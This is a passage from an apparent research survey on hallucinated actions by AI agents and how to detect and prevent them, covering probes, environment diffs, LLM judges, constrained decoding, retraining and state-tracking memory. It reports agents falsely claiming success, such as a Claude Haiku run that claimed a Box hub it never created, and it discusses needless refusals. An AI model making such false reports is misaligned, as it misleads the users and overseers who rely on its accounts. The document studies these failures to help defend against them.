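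The dataset contains 3,210 runs from three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some tasks were impossible, for example because the file reader was broken or the required file contained nothing relevant. The agent gave a false report in 940 runs and an honest one in 839. In the other 1,431, it completed a solvable task.

On held-out test runs, the probe caught 83–88% of the false reports, and 73–78% of its alarms were correct. Its AUROC, which measures how reliably it ranks false reports above honest ones, was 0.91–0.93. The best AUROC from a language-model judge was 0.83–0.84, but the judges were older models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

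Part of the probe's score may come from solving an easier problem. Every false report came from an impossible task. A detector that merely recognized impossible tasks would rank the false reports above all 1,431 successes and level with the 839 honest failures. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC across the whole dataset would be

(1,431 + 839/2) / 2,270 = 0.82

The probe does better than this, so it can also tell some false reports from honest admissions of failure. But it beats this score by much less than it beats random guessing, which would score 0.5.

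The probe can also miss a plain fabrication. In one task, Qwen3-14B had to find the final ingredient of a puzzle in a presentation that contained only random filler. It answered "Philosopher's Stone", and the probe put the risk of a false report at 0.04%.

The probe transferred unevenly to new situations. When the researchers left one of three prompt styles out of training, the probe still scored 0.90–0.93 on that style. When they left out web research tasks, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.498 on those tasks, no better than chance. Adding four labeled examples for each combination of prompt style and outcome raised this to 0.842. A developer who gives an agent a new kind of tool would probably need to collect new examples before relying on such a probe.

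Scoring a step takes less than 0.2 milliseconds once the hidden state is available, while the judges took one to three seconds per run. This speed lets MCAIR intervene during the run. When the risk is high, it tells the agent to review what it has actually obtained. On impossible tasks with a neutral prompt, this lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of false reports from 73.6% to 16.4%. Instructing the agent to report failures honestly lowered the rate to 33.1% without the probe and 9.8% with it. The researchers did not test the intervention on solvable tasks, where a false alarm might lead an agent to deny a real success.

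All these methods need information from inside the model. Companies that offer models only through an API don't normally provide hidden states, so their customers can't build such detectors, though the companies can. Xu, Song and colleagues also note that each model needs its own probe.

### Comparing the trace with what changed

After an agent has acted, a checker can compare the agent's report with its trace, as OverclaimBench and FaithDetector do. But the trace can also be misleading, as in the `archive` example, where all three moves returned "OK". Checking the environment itself is more reliable.

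Agent-Diff does this for copies of Slack, Linear, Google Calendar and the file-storage service Box. A program records the contents of the service's database before and after each run, then lists the differences:

- Added entries exist only in the second record.
- Deleted entries exist only in the first record.
- Modified entries have the same ID in both records but different contents.

For each of the 224 tasks, Pysklo and colleagues specify in advance which changes should appear. Any other change, except to details such as timestamps, fails the task. An agent that sends the right message but also deletes an unrelated one scores zero. In the `archive` example, the program would check for a folder containing three reports. It would find one file named `archive`, with the other two reports missing, whatever the agent had claimed or its tools had returned.

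In one run, checking the database exposed a false report of success. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a Box "hub", a shared page for organizing content, and add eight files to it. It used the wrong part of Box's interface, and its attempt to add a file returned only empty values. It then reported that it had created the hub, added the files and verified the result. The database contained no hub, so the run scored zero.

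One way to detect a hallucinated action is to compare a record of the environment with a description of the correct outcome. A benchmark has both, but a company whose agent handles thousands of different requests usually doesn't have a description for each one. The company can still list the changes and have someone review the surprising ones, such as deletions the user did not ask for. The comparison also misses false beliefs that don't change the environment, such as one that only leads the agent to answer a question about a file incorrectly.

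Nor does a list of changes explain why a run failed. An agent may have invented a fact or simply planned badly. To separate these causes, Pysklo and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash label the errors in a sample of traces. Its instructions included these kinds of hallucination:

| Label | What the agent does | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Claims success although the evidence shows that the task is unfinished | Overclaim |
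| Action | Claims an action that does not appear in the trace | Overclaim |
| State | Makes up a fact about the environment, such as a file that does not exist | False state belief |
| Capability | Invents an endpoint or assumes that a tool can do something it can't | Invented call, in the first case |
| Context | Refers to information that appears nowhere in the prompt, trace or results | Depends on how the agent uses it |
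| Parameter | Presents an invented ID, name, date or address as real | Invented value in a valid call |

Gemini found at least one hallucination in 36.8% of 3,955 runs, not counting invented parameter values, which the researchers grouped with other parameter errors. The rate ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. In about half of the runs, the agent had no documentation for the service, so the overall rate reflects unusually difficult conditions. The labels are also less certain than the record of changes, because Gemini saw each run's score before labeling it and may have been more likely to find hallucinations in failed runs.

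### Asking a second model

When no program can decide whether an action was justified, developers often ask another model to judge it. Zhang and colleagues checked the judges used in MIRAGE-Bench by comparing three models' scores with human labels on 160 responses, using the benchmark's three-way scoring.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Accuracy on hallucinated actions alone |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.6% | 78.9% |
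| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.6% |

Some of the disagreement comes from random variation. In two more runs with a setting that makes its answers vary, o4-mini matched its original verdicts 84.9% and 81.9% of the time. Each judge also received a single action to assess and instructions written for the type of trap in that scenario, whereas a judge monitoring ordinary work would have to find the suspicious step first.

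AgentHallu tests that harder task. Liu, Yang and colleagues collected 693 traces from seven kinds of agent, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of them, the agent reached a plausible but wrong answer. The researchers tested thirteen models on detecting whether each trace contained a hallucination and, if so, finding the step where it began.

The models did moderately well at the first part. GPT-5 had the best macro-F1, at 70.2%, compared with 48.5% for random guessing. Finding the step was much harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the right step 41.1% of the time, while the eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely above the 8.7% expected from guessing. The table shows how often three of the five proprietary models found the right step, along with the average for all five.

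| Type of hallucination | Random guess | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 9.6% | 31.3% | 25.4% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | 8.8% | 26.8% | 45.1% | 30.5% | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | 10.3% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | 7.4% | 39.7% | 50.7% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| Tool use | 7.2% | 4.9% | 14.6% | 19.4% | 11.6% |
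| All types | 8.7% | 32.7% | 41.1% | 33.4% | 35.7% |

Tool use was the hardest category by far, and GPT-5 did worse than random guessing on it. The category includes wrong arguments, unnecessary calls, missing calls and conflicts between simultaneous calls. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that the judges have trouble tracking the environment's state. A judge can see a faulty calculation in the text of a step, but it may recognize a wrong argument only if it has tracked what an earlier call changed.

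Human annotators agreed more often on traces from tool-use tasks, choosing the same step in 85.4% of them before discussing their disagreements, compared with 77.9% of traces overall. However, the annotators had the correct answers and suggestions from other models, whereas the judges had only the question and the trace.

The average accuracy of three models fell from 29.9% on traces of up to five steps to 11.4% on those with at least eleven. Showing the judge one step at a time raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but more than tripled the number of input tokens. This step-by-step approach did not improve GPT-5's ability to tell whether a trace contained a hallucination at all.

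AgentHallu probably understates how well the tested models would do on ordinary traces. The researchers used four of the thirteen tested models to screen the traces and removed every case on which all four agreed, which would have included many easy ones. The tested models also date from 2025 or earlier, and FaithDetector's results suggest that newer ones can do better. Confident language can also mislead judges that assess a whole run, as Advani found.

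### How many alarms would be false?

A detector that works well in a study can be frustrating in practice, because hallucinated actions may be much rarer in ordinary work. Let p be the share of calls that are wrong, r the share of wrong calls that the detector catches, and f the share of correct calls that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

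The next table applies the catch and false-alarm rates from Healy and colleagues' study to 10,000 calls. For illustration, it assumes that 1% of the calls, or 100, are wrong and that the detectors would work as well outside the study as they did in it.

| Detector for | Wrong calls caught | Correct calls flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53 | 297 | 85% |
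| Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1,782 | 97% |
| Qwen 7B | 62 | 2,376 | 97% |

In the study, 86% of the detector's alarms for GPT-OSS-20B were correct, because almost a quarter of the model's calls were wrong. If the error rate were 10%, 66% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, and at 1%, only 15% would be.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the software responds by looking up a customer number or listing a folder, the detector for GPT-OSS-20B would cause 350 extra lookups and give the agent a chance to correct 53 errors. If a person has to review every alarm, about six in seven reviews would be unnecessary, and the reviewer might start approving calls without looking closely. A developer could reduce the number of reviews by using the detector only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions and payments, while still checking every call against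 the tool list.

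## Can invented calls be prevented?

Developers can block names that don't exist, show the model current documentation, return errors so it can try again, or train it to decline. Only blocking can guarantee that the model never writes an invented name, but it doesn't ensure the model picks the right tool.

### Blocking a name as the model writes it

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding changes how the software picks. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure:

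1. The developer defines what the output may contain, such as a list of tool names.
2. At each step, the software works out which tokens could come next without breaking those rules.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It picks the next token from those that remain.

If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

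p′(t) = m(t) × p(t) / Σ m(u) × p(u)

where the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary.

In a hypothetical example, an accounting agent has three tools: `get_invoice`, `send_invoice` and `delete_invoice`. A user asks it to cancel an invoice, which normally means marking it void but keeping the record. None of the tools does this, and the model starts to write `cancel_invoice`.

| First token | Model's probability | Permitted | Probability after masking |
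|---|---|---|---|
| `cancel` | 0.80 | No | 0 |
| `delete` | 0.12 | Yes | 0.63 |
| `get` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.26 |
| `send` | 0.02 | Yes | 0.11 |
| All others | 0.01 | No | 0 |

If the software picks `delete`, the name can only become `delete_invoice`, and the agent deletes the record. Without masking, the agent would probably have called the nonexistent `cancel_invoice`, received an error and left the invoice intact.

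Forcing a model to use a listed name can also lower accuracy when a suitable tool exists. In *Brief Is Better*, Xuan Qi (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 200 tasks with two to four tools each. The model got 82.5% right when it reasoned briefly and then wrote the call freely, but 63.5% when the software made it use the listed name it gave the highest probability.

Constraints help most when a model often writes malformed calls. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that constraints raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at choosing tools from 49.5% to 78.1% on RoTBench, mainly by removing format errors. But in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama and Mistral models that already wrote well-formed calls gained nothing from them.

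### What a strict schema guarantees

A strict schema applies the same method to the whole call, including its arguments. *Enhancing Accuracy and Maintainability in Nuclear Plant Data Retrieval* (2025) describes how OpenAI's structured output mode converts the developer's schema into a grammar, then masks any token that would violate that grammar, so the output always has the specified structure.

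In the earlier refund example, a strict schema would have prevented the three calls that the simple check rejected. It would still have accepted the other two, which contained a made-up customer number and a nonexistent command.

*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports a case in which constraints stopped a model from calling `todo.complete`, which was not on its tool list. In other cases, calls fitted the schema but still failed because they contained the wrong location or left out optional arguments that the task needed.

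### Can the model still decline?

If the grammar permits only tool names, the model has to call one. Developers can add an option such as "None", but small models may use it too rarely. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 400 questions, in both English and Korean. Half the questions required a tool and half had no suitable one.

The models chose tools better under the constraint than when they generated freely, in all six combinations of model and language. But the constraint clearly reduced correct refusals in four of the six, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and made no clear difference in the other two. The 4-billion-parameter model correctly declined 57.0% of the English questions that had no suitable tool when it generated freely, and 48.2% under the constraint.

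This happens even though "None" is a permitted answer. Lee's software always picked the most probable token, so masking could not change an answer that would have been exactly "None". It could change one that began differently, such as "Answer: None", because the model had to choose between a tool name and "None" at the first token. This is consistent with *Constrained Decoding* (2026), which proves that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected output format stay the same. A developer could avoid some of the loss by letting the model reason freely first and constraining only the call.

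### Extending the list to packages and project code

*PackMonitor* applies masking to package names. It stays inactive until the model writes `pip install`. After that, each token must keep the name consistent with at least one of 706,618 packages on PyPI, and the model can end the name only when it matches one exactly.

A model asked to install Protocol Buffers, for example, may start to write `google-protobuf`, because programs import the library as `google.protobuf`. PackMonitor blocks this name because it is not on the list. But if the model has already written `google-`, it can no longer write the correct name, `protobuf`, and has to finish with some other package whose name starts with `google-`.

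In tests of five older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 3.3–8.4% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. PackMonitor reduced this to zero but made responses take 7–28% longer. Retraining a model on correct package names was less effective and made it much worse at programming. On another test, retraining lowered DeepSeek-Coder's rate of nonexistent packages from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. PackMonitor did not change the share of problems solved.

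The tests covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers, so they excluded the dependency files that coding agents often edit. They also checked only whether a package existed, not whether it was safe or suited the task.

Functions in a company's own code are harder for a model to recall, because they probably weren't in its training data. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested four code models at Huawei. The models hallucinated 12.75% of calls to outside libraries and 85.25% of calls to the project's own functions. Even with the valid functions listed in the prompt, the rate was still 44%.

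The MARIN method analyzes the project to find which functions the program can call at a given point, then masks all other names. On recent Java projects, it lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 73.6% compared with adding similar code to the prompt. The open models in these tests date from 2023, and newer ones may make better use of a list in the prompt.

### Showing the model current documentation

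Masking requires a complete list of valid names and control over how the software picks tokens. A developer who lacks one or both can still search for relevant documentation and add it to the prompt. In 2023, Patil and colleagues trained a model called Gorilla to write calls using retrieved documentation.

Documentation is especially useful when a library has changed since the model's training. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrote a program with LangChain, a fast-changing library for building AI applications. Three of the program's imports failed. One was for `PyPDFLoader`, a real component, from `langchain.document_loaders`, but the developers had moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

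Majdoub and colleagues built a system that works in four stages:

1. A model lists the libraries that a task needs.
2. Software searches the web for their documentation and extracts import lines and short examples.
3. The model writes the program using this material.
4. Software compiles the program and installs missing packages, and a model compares the code with the documentation. If they find errors, the program goes back for correction.

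The system was tested on 300 tasks involving LangChain and similar libraries. Each pair of figures in the table compares a plain prompt with the full system.

| Model | Invented libraries or components | All library errors | Programs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 → 11 | 168 → 104 | 81% → 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31 → 13 | 196 → 114 | 71% → 83% |
| Qwen3 | 37 → 18 | 212 → 122 | 67% → 82% |
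| Mistral | 20 → 13 | 302 → 137 | 64% → 78% |
| Llama 3 | 48 → 21 | 339 → 176 | 61% → 77% |

Invented names fell by more than half in most models, but every model still produced some. The improvement also varied by type of error. For example, GPT-5's wrong import paths fell only from 35 to 31. Programs counted as correct if they compiled and used their libraries properly, so some of them might still fail when run.

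Documentation contributed more than any other part of the system. Removing it raised DeepSeek-V3's errors from 114 to 177, close to the 196 it made with a plain prompt.

### Returning an error so that the model can retry

If the model still makes an invented call, an error message gives it a chance to correct the call. An error that lists the available tools is more useful than a bare "unknown tool" message because it gives the model the correct names.

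In Majdoub and colleagues' system, adding feedback to documentation reduced errors. DeepSeek-V3 made 114 errors with the full system, 132 without the stage that compiles the program, and 149 without the model that checks the code. The system typically needed about two rounds of correction, but some programs still failed after the last permitted round.

Retries often fail when the error message identifies the mistake but doesn't show how to correct it. In the earlier Linear example, the agent responded to the error by guessing a number that was in the right format but stood for the wrong priority, so it would not trigger another format error.

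Retries also do little if the model has no new information. In the PackMonitor tests, asking models to check their own package names and try again lowered the share of invented names only from 8.4% to 7.6% for DeepSeek-Coder, and from 5.7% to 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. When no suitable tool exists, retrying may even make things worse, since each attempt is another chance to call a real tool that does something the user didn't want.

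### Training a model to ask or decline

Most training data for tool use consists of successful calls. Xu and colleagues found that increasing this data from 1,000 to 5,000 examples helped a model complete more tasks but did not reduce its rate of hallucinated calls. They suggest that the model learned how to make correct calls but not what to do when no correct call was possible.

Their method, Relign, adds two actions. `ChangeTools` lets the model ask for different tools, and `TalkToUser` lets it ask for missing information or tell the user that it cannot continue. The training has two stages:

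1. The model learns from 10,000 example tasks. The researchers left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000 with unsuitable ones, and removed necessary information from the other 3,000. The right responses to the altered tasks are the new actions.
2. The model attempts tasks, and GPT-4o sorts its actions into correct calls, new actions and hallucinated calls. Further training then teaches the model to prefer a correct call to a new action, and a new action to a hallucinated call.

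RelyToolBench, the benchmark used to test Relign, has 348 solvable tasks, 262 with missing information and 348 with unsuitable tools. The table shows the average share of each task's calls that were hallucinated and the reliable pass rate, which excludes successes that depended on a hallucinated call.

| Model | Hallucinated calls | Reliable pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLaMA 7B | 56.5% → 18.3% | 62.5% → 69.1% |
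| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.8% → 14.6% | 65.3% → 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2% → 17.6% | 65.1% → 73.0% |
| GPT-4o, without Relign | 8.3% | 74.8% |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination rate to 23.4%. The training and test tasks are similar because the researchers removed tools and information in much the same way for both. Relign had a smaller effect on APIBench, a separate test of calls to machine-learning libraries. When the prompt included the right documentation, the hallucination rate for one group of libraries fell from 9.3% to 6.5%.

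### The cost of declining too often

A model trained to decline may also decline tasks it could have completed. Xu and colleagues report that Relign improved results on both solvable and unsolvable tasks, so this was not a large problem on their benchmark. But about 64% of the benchmark's tasks are unsolvable, probably a far higher share than in ordinary work.

Suppose a method prevents wrong calls on 70% of unsolvable tasks but makes the model decline 3% of solvable ones. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 tasks.

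| Share of tasks that are unsolvable | Wrong calls prevented | Solvable tasks declined |
|---|---|---|
| 64%, as in RelyToolBench | 448 | 11 |
| 2% | 14 | 29 |

In the second row, the method causes two needless refusals for every wrong call it prevents. That could still be worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, since a needless question does much less harm than a payment to the wrong person. For an agent that only looks up the weather, it would mostly be annoying. Paired tests such as AgentAbstain would show these needless refusals more clearly than an average over mostly unsolvable tasks.

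### Remedies that work on one tool list

Most evaluations keep the tool names and descriptions fixed. Qi and colleagues tested whether remedies still work when these change, using the same six kinds of tool list as in their study of habits. They tried five existing methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B. Three of the methods retrain the model:

- Relign
- Gorilla
- PALADIN, which uses examples of agents recovering from faults

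The other two, LinSteer and PRISMS, adjust the model's internal activity while it runs, which is called steering.

The researchers tuned all five methods on the original tool list, where they lowered the error rate by an average of 8.0 percentage points. But errors rose on most of the altered lists, and no method lowered the average over all six. Qi and colleagues call this hallucination escape.

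The results for each list show that the reported harm, a 13.5-point increase across the other five lists, is a total. The average increase is 2.7 points per list. Over all six lists, the average error rate rose by only about 0.9 points. For PRISMS, the increase was small enough to be due to chance.

A developer whose tools rarely change could still benefit from these methods. If the average figures held elsewhere, a method that cuts errors by 8.0 points on familiar tool lists and raises them by 2.7 points on altered ones would reduce errors overall as long as less than about three-quarters of the agent's work involved altered lists.

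Fixing an error on one request could also cause an error on another that used the same list. The researchers wrote 120 pairs of related requests that need different tools, such as converting euros at the latest rate and finding the rate on a past date. When a method corrected an error on one request, it introduced one on the other about 40% of the time. Total errors on these pairs still fell, but only by 9–18%.

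This is probably because the methods strengthen a model's existing habits. After treatment, the models chose their usual tools more consistently, even without a tool list, and the methods that strengthened these habits most also raised average errors most. Qi and colleagues tested this more directly by splitting LinSteer's adjustment to Llama-3.1-8B into a part that strengthened the habit and a part that did not. The full adjustment raised average errors by 0.7 points. Without the habit-strengthening part, average errors fell by 0.5 points, and the method kept more than half of its benefit on the original list.

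### Directing attention to the current list

Qi and colleagues' remedy, EscapeGuard, is meant to make the model rely more on the tool list it has been given. It uses the probes described earlier, which estimate from the model's internal activity whether the list conflicts with a habit. EscapeGuard intervenes only if the estimated conflict, P, is above a threshold, τ.

The intervention changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The model gives every earlier token a score, z, and converts the scores into weights. When P is above τ, EscapeGuard raises the scores of the relevant tokens:

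z′ = z + λ × (P − τ) / (1 − τ)

While the model is choosing a tool, the relevant tokens are the names and descriptions of all the listed tools. Once it has chosen, they are that tool's argument schema. λ is the maximum increase in each relevant token's score. The researchers used τ = 0.6 and λ = 1.8, so a conflict estimate of 0.8 adds 1.8 × (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.9 to each score, which makes the weight of those tokens about 2.5 times as large relative to the rest of the context.

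The table compares error rates for Llama-3.1-8B. RoTTuning, a sixth existing method, trains the model on altered tool and argument names.

| Change to the list | No remedy | Gorilla | RoTTuning | EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 13.2% | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| New tool name | 50.4% | 58.9% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| New description | 31.5% | 34.5% | 35.2% | 8.1% |
| New argument names* | 46.1% | 44.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
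| All three changes* | 59.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% | 25.4% |
| Similar tools added | 38.0% | 42.3% | 43.1% | 24.3% |
| Average | 41.4% | 43.4% | 35.8% | 17.2% |

*These rows also count calls to the right tool with invalid or incorrect arguments.

EscapeGuard has the lowest error rate in every row. It also roughly halved the average error rate for two newer models, from 23.6% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 21.2% to 11.1% for GLM-5.3-Flash. When no listed tool could do the job, Llama-3.1-8B made a wrong call on 29.6% of tasks, down from 41.3%.

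The comparison with the first five methods is not quite even, because the researchers trained EscapeGuard's probes on examples that included renamed tools, while those methods had only the original lists. RoTTuning is a fairer comparison because its training included altered names. It lowered the average, but it made errors more common when the description changed or similar tools were added to the list, neither of which its training had covered.

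EscapeGuard slows the model by 4–6%. Like the internal detectors described earlier, it requires access to the model's hidden states. Retraining its probes for a new model version takes 15–25 minutes.

Similar-looking tools remain a problem. When the list included them, Llama-3.1-8B still chose wrongly almost a quarter of the time. EscapeGuard directs the model's attention to every tool's name and description, including the misleading ones, and the model still has to tell them apart.

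The method also does little to prevent wrong argument values. Across four standard benchmarks, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate of invented argument names from 8.7% to 3.5%, but errors in values fell only from 7.3% to 6.5%. In another test, the researchers changed how tools accepted information, such as by requiring a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool much more often with EscapeGuard, but wrong values fell only from 12.8% to 12.1%. Even if the model pays more attention to the word "Fahrenheit", it still has to convert the temperature, which ordinary code could do reliably.

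## How can an agent's picture of state be kept accurate?

An agent can call a real tool with valid arguments and still do damage because it is wrong about the state of the environment. Better memory reduces these errors, but memory only records an earlier state. The most reliable remedy is for the agent to check the environment when it acts.

A tool can do this for the agent. If `move_file` in the `archive` example had returned an error when the folder didn't exist, step 4 would have left the January report where it was. The agent would still have held a false belief, but acting on it would have caused only a failed call. On Linux, `mv jan.pdf archive/` fails if the folder does not exist, while `mv jan.pdf archive`, without the final slash, renames the file to `archive`.

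### Editing a file safely

Suppose an agent has to add a currency to an online shop's settings file while a colleague is working on the same file. A careful edit has five steps:

1. The agent reads the file, and the software around it records the file's version. One way is to compute a hash, a short code that changes when the contents change.
2. The agent sends its edit.
3. The software computes the hash again and refuses the edit if the two codes differ.
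4. If they match, the software writes the new contents.
5. The software reads the file back and shows the agent the result.

The costs below are illustrative and assume a file of 3,000 tokens.

| Safeguard | Error it catches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require a read first | The agent edits the file from memory or by guesswork | One call and 3,000 tokens |
| Compare versions | Somebody changed the file after the agent read it | No tokens if the versions match, another 3,000 if they don't |
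| Read back | The write failed, or another program altered the result | About 100 tokens if the software returns only the changed lines |

Coding agents enforce different parts of this procedure. In 2025, Claude Code's editing tool rejected an edit if the agent had not read the file in the current session, or if the file had changed since it was read. OpenAI's Codex used patches that included some of the surrounding lines, and applied a patch only if it found those lines in the file. This caught changes next to the edit but not changes further away. Both checks covered only the editing tool, so a script that the agent wrote and ran, like the one that deleted 48,000 files, would bypass them. No published trial appears to have compared agents with and without these checks, so it is unclear how many bad edits they prevent.

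A matching version proves only that the file is still the version the agent read. The agent can still use an old value from elsewhere in its context, as in state drift. After compaction, the software may also have a record that the agent read the file when the contents are no longer in the context. Clearing these records at each compaction would force the agent to read the file again.

The edit may also depend on a second file. If the agent reads the tax rules in one file and then edits the checkout code in another, looking for changes in the checkout file won't reveal that somebody has changed the tax rules. The software would have to confirm that neither file has changed since the agent read it.

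### The gap between the check and the write

Another program can still change the file between steps 3 and 4. In this invented sequence, the shop's free-shipping threshold starts at 100.

| Time | Event | Threshold on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The software compares versions, and they match | 100 |
| 5 ms | The colleague saves a new threshold | 50 |
| 10 ms | The software writes the agent's copy of the file | 100 |

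The agent has undone the colleague's change, and reading the file back won't reveal this because the file contains exactly what the agent meant to write.

An atomic conditional write closes the gap by making the check and the write a single operation that nothing can interrupt. A database can do this with one command:

`UPDATE settings SET content = '...', version = 8 WHERE name = 'shop' AND version = 7`

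If the colleague has already saved version 8, no row matches, but many databases still report a successful command that changed zero rows. The tool must turn that result into an explicit error, or the failure goes unsignalled. Many web services offer a similar safeguard, in which the request includes the version the agent last saw and the server rejects the request if that version is out of date.

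Ordinary file systems have no built-in way to write to a file only if its contents haven't changed. A program can write a temporary file and rename it over the old one in a single step, which prevents half-written files but still replaces whatever is there. Locking the file works only if a colleague's editor respects the lock. For code, it is usually easier to give the agent its own copy and merge the changes through Git, which flags conflicting edits to the same lines.

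### Progression of States

Checking a file or record before each write does not help an agent keep track of dozens of facts over a long task. Most agents have to work these out from the history at every step. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, propose a system called Progression of States, or PoS, which maintains such a record:

1. The agent lists the relevant objects, their states and how they relate, with a source and a confidence level for each state and relation. It also lists the gaps, meaning what it still has to find out or accomplish.
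2. It chooses one gap to work on and takes an action.
3. It drafts an update to the record from the result.
4. A checker called the Belief Sentinel looks for entries that contradict each other or the evidence, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed. The Sentinel is a separate call to the same model.
5. The agent considers the objections and revises the draft, which then replaces the old record.

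PoS also checks whether the agent is stuck, using its last eight updates. In simplified form, the health score is

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

where P is the share of gaps that have stayed open throughout, S is the share of updates without progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurs. PoS calculates P separately for missing information and unfinished work, and uses whichever gives the lower score. It intervenes when H is 0.25 or less. If every gap is still open and only one of the eight updates made progress, S is 0.875 and H is at most 0.125, so PoS intervenes.

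The intervention depends on the pattern. An agent whose picture has stopped changing must not repeat the same action, one that is going in circles must break the cycle, and one that has drifted must return to its chosen gap. In one test, an agent investigating a slow inventory service kept searching logs that could not distinguish a slow database from a problem inside the program. PoS prompted it to look for evidence that would separate the two. After three more unhelpful actions, it checked processor activity and went on to submit the right diagnosis.

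### Did the explicit record help?

Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three models on household chores (ALFWorld), office-style tasks with tools (LOCA-Bench), faults in computer systems (RCA-100) and medical diagnosis (ClinDiag). The table shows the success rates for Qwen3.7-Plus. The second row gives the best result on each benchmark among four other methods of managing context.

| Method | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
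|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Best alternative | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without consistency checks | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| PoS without recovery from loops | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

PoS had the best overall score on every benchmark with all three models, though some of the margins were small. With GLM-5.3, for example, it completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 128 for the best alternative.

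On LOCA-Bench, the benefit of PoS came from its consistency checks on the agent's written beliefs. Without the checks, PoS still wrote beliefs down but did only about as well as the full history with Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.3, and slightly worse with Kimi-K3.

On RCA-100, Qwen3.7-Plus used about 1.8 million tokens per case with PoS, five times the 356,000 it used with the full history. Most of the extra tokens went to updating and checking the record. The methods had the same limit on actions but not on tokens, so a plain agent might also have improved if it had used the extra tokens to review its work.

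An accurate record doesn't guarantee that the agent can act on it. In the LOCA-Bench category that required the most changes to the environment, PoS succeeded only 36–41% of the time. The benchmarks measure task success, not how many entries in the record were false or how many errors the Sentinel caught.

### BeliefMem: keeping several possibilities open

The PoS record contains the agent's best estimate. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces BeliefMem, which stores competing conclusions, each with its own score. In the paper's example, an agent's calls to a service, API X, keep timing out. An ordinary memory might store "API X failed", so the agent would avoid the service and never discover that it had recovered. BeliefMem can also store "API X is temporarily limiting requests", which gives the agent a reason to try again.

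A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports a conclusion whose score is p, the new score is

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − e), 0.99)

where e is the strength of the evidence. If "API X failed" starts at 0.7 and another timeout has a strength of 0.5, the score rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, the score drops to 0.25 and the system keeps the old value as history.

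The formula treats each observation as independent evidence, which can make the agent overconfident. Five more timeouts of strength 0.5 would raise the score from 0.7 to the maximum of 0.99, even if all five came from the same brief outage. Conclusions with a score of 0.9 also may not be right 90% of the time, because the scores rely on a language model's estimates of evidence strength, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge are uncalibrated.

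On ALFWorld, an agent with BeliefMem completed 59.9% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the next-best method and 22.3% with no memory. The success rate fell to 28.7% when the system kept only the most likely conclusion about each fact, and to 51.8% when it kept all the conclusions but hid their scores. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore came from keeping the competing conclusions visible. But the next-best method did well without storing them, so they are not essential.

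These results provide little evidence about how well the memory tracks a changing environment. The researchers built it from recorded expert runs before the test began, so the agent was mainly reusing old lessons. In a separate test, they chose 102 cases in which a wrong conclusion outranked the right one, then supplied a mix of valid and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected almost twice as many cases as a memory that stored single conclusions. But the researchers supplied the corrective evidence, and an agent that has stopped calling API X would have to decide to look for it.

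### FlowState: keeping a link to the evidence

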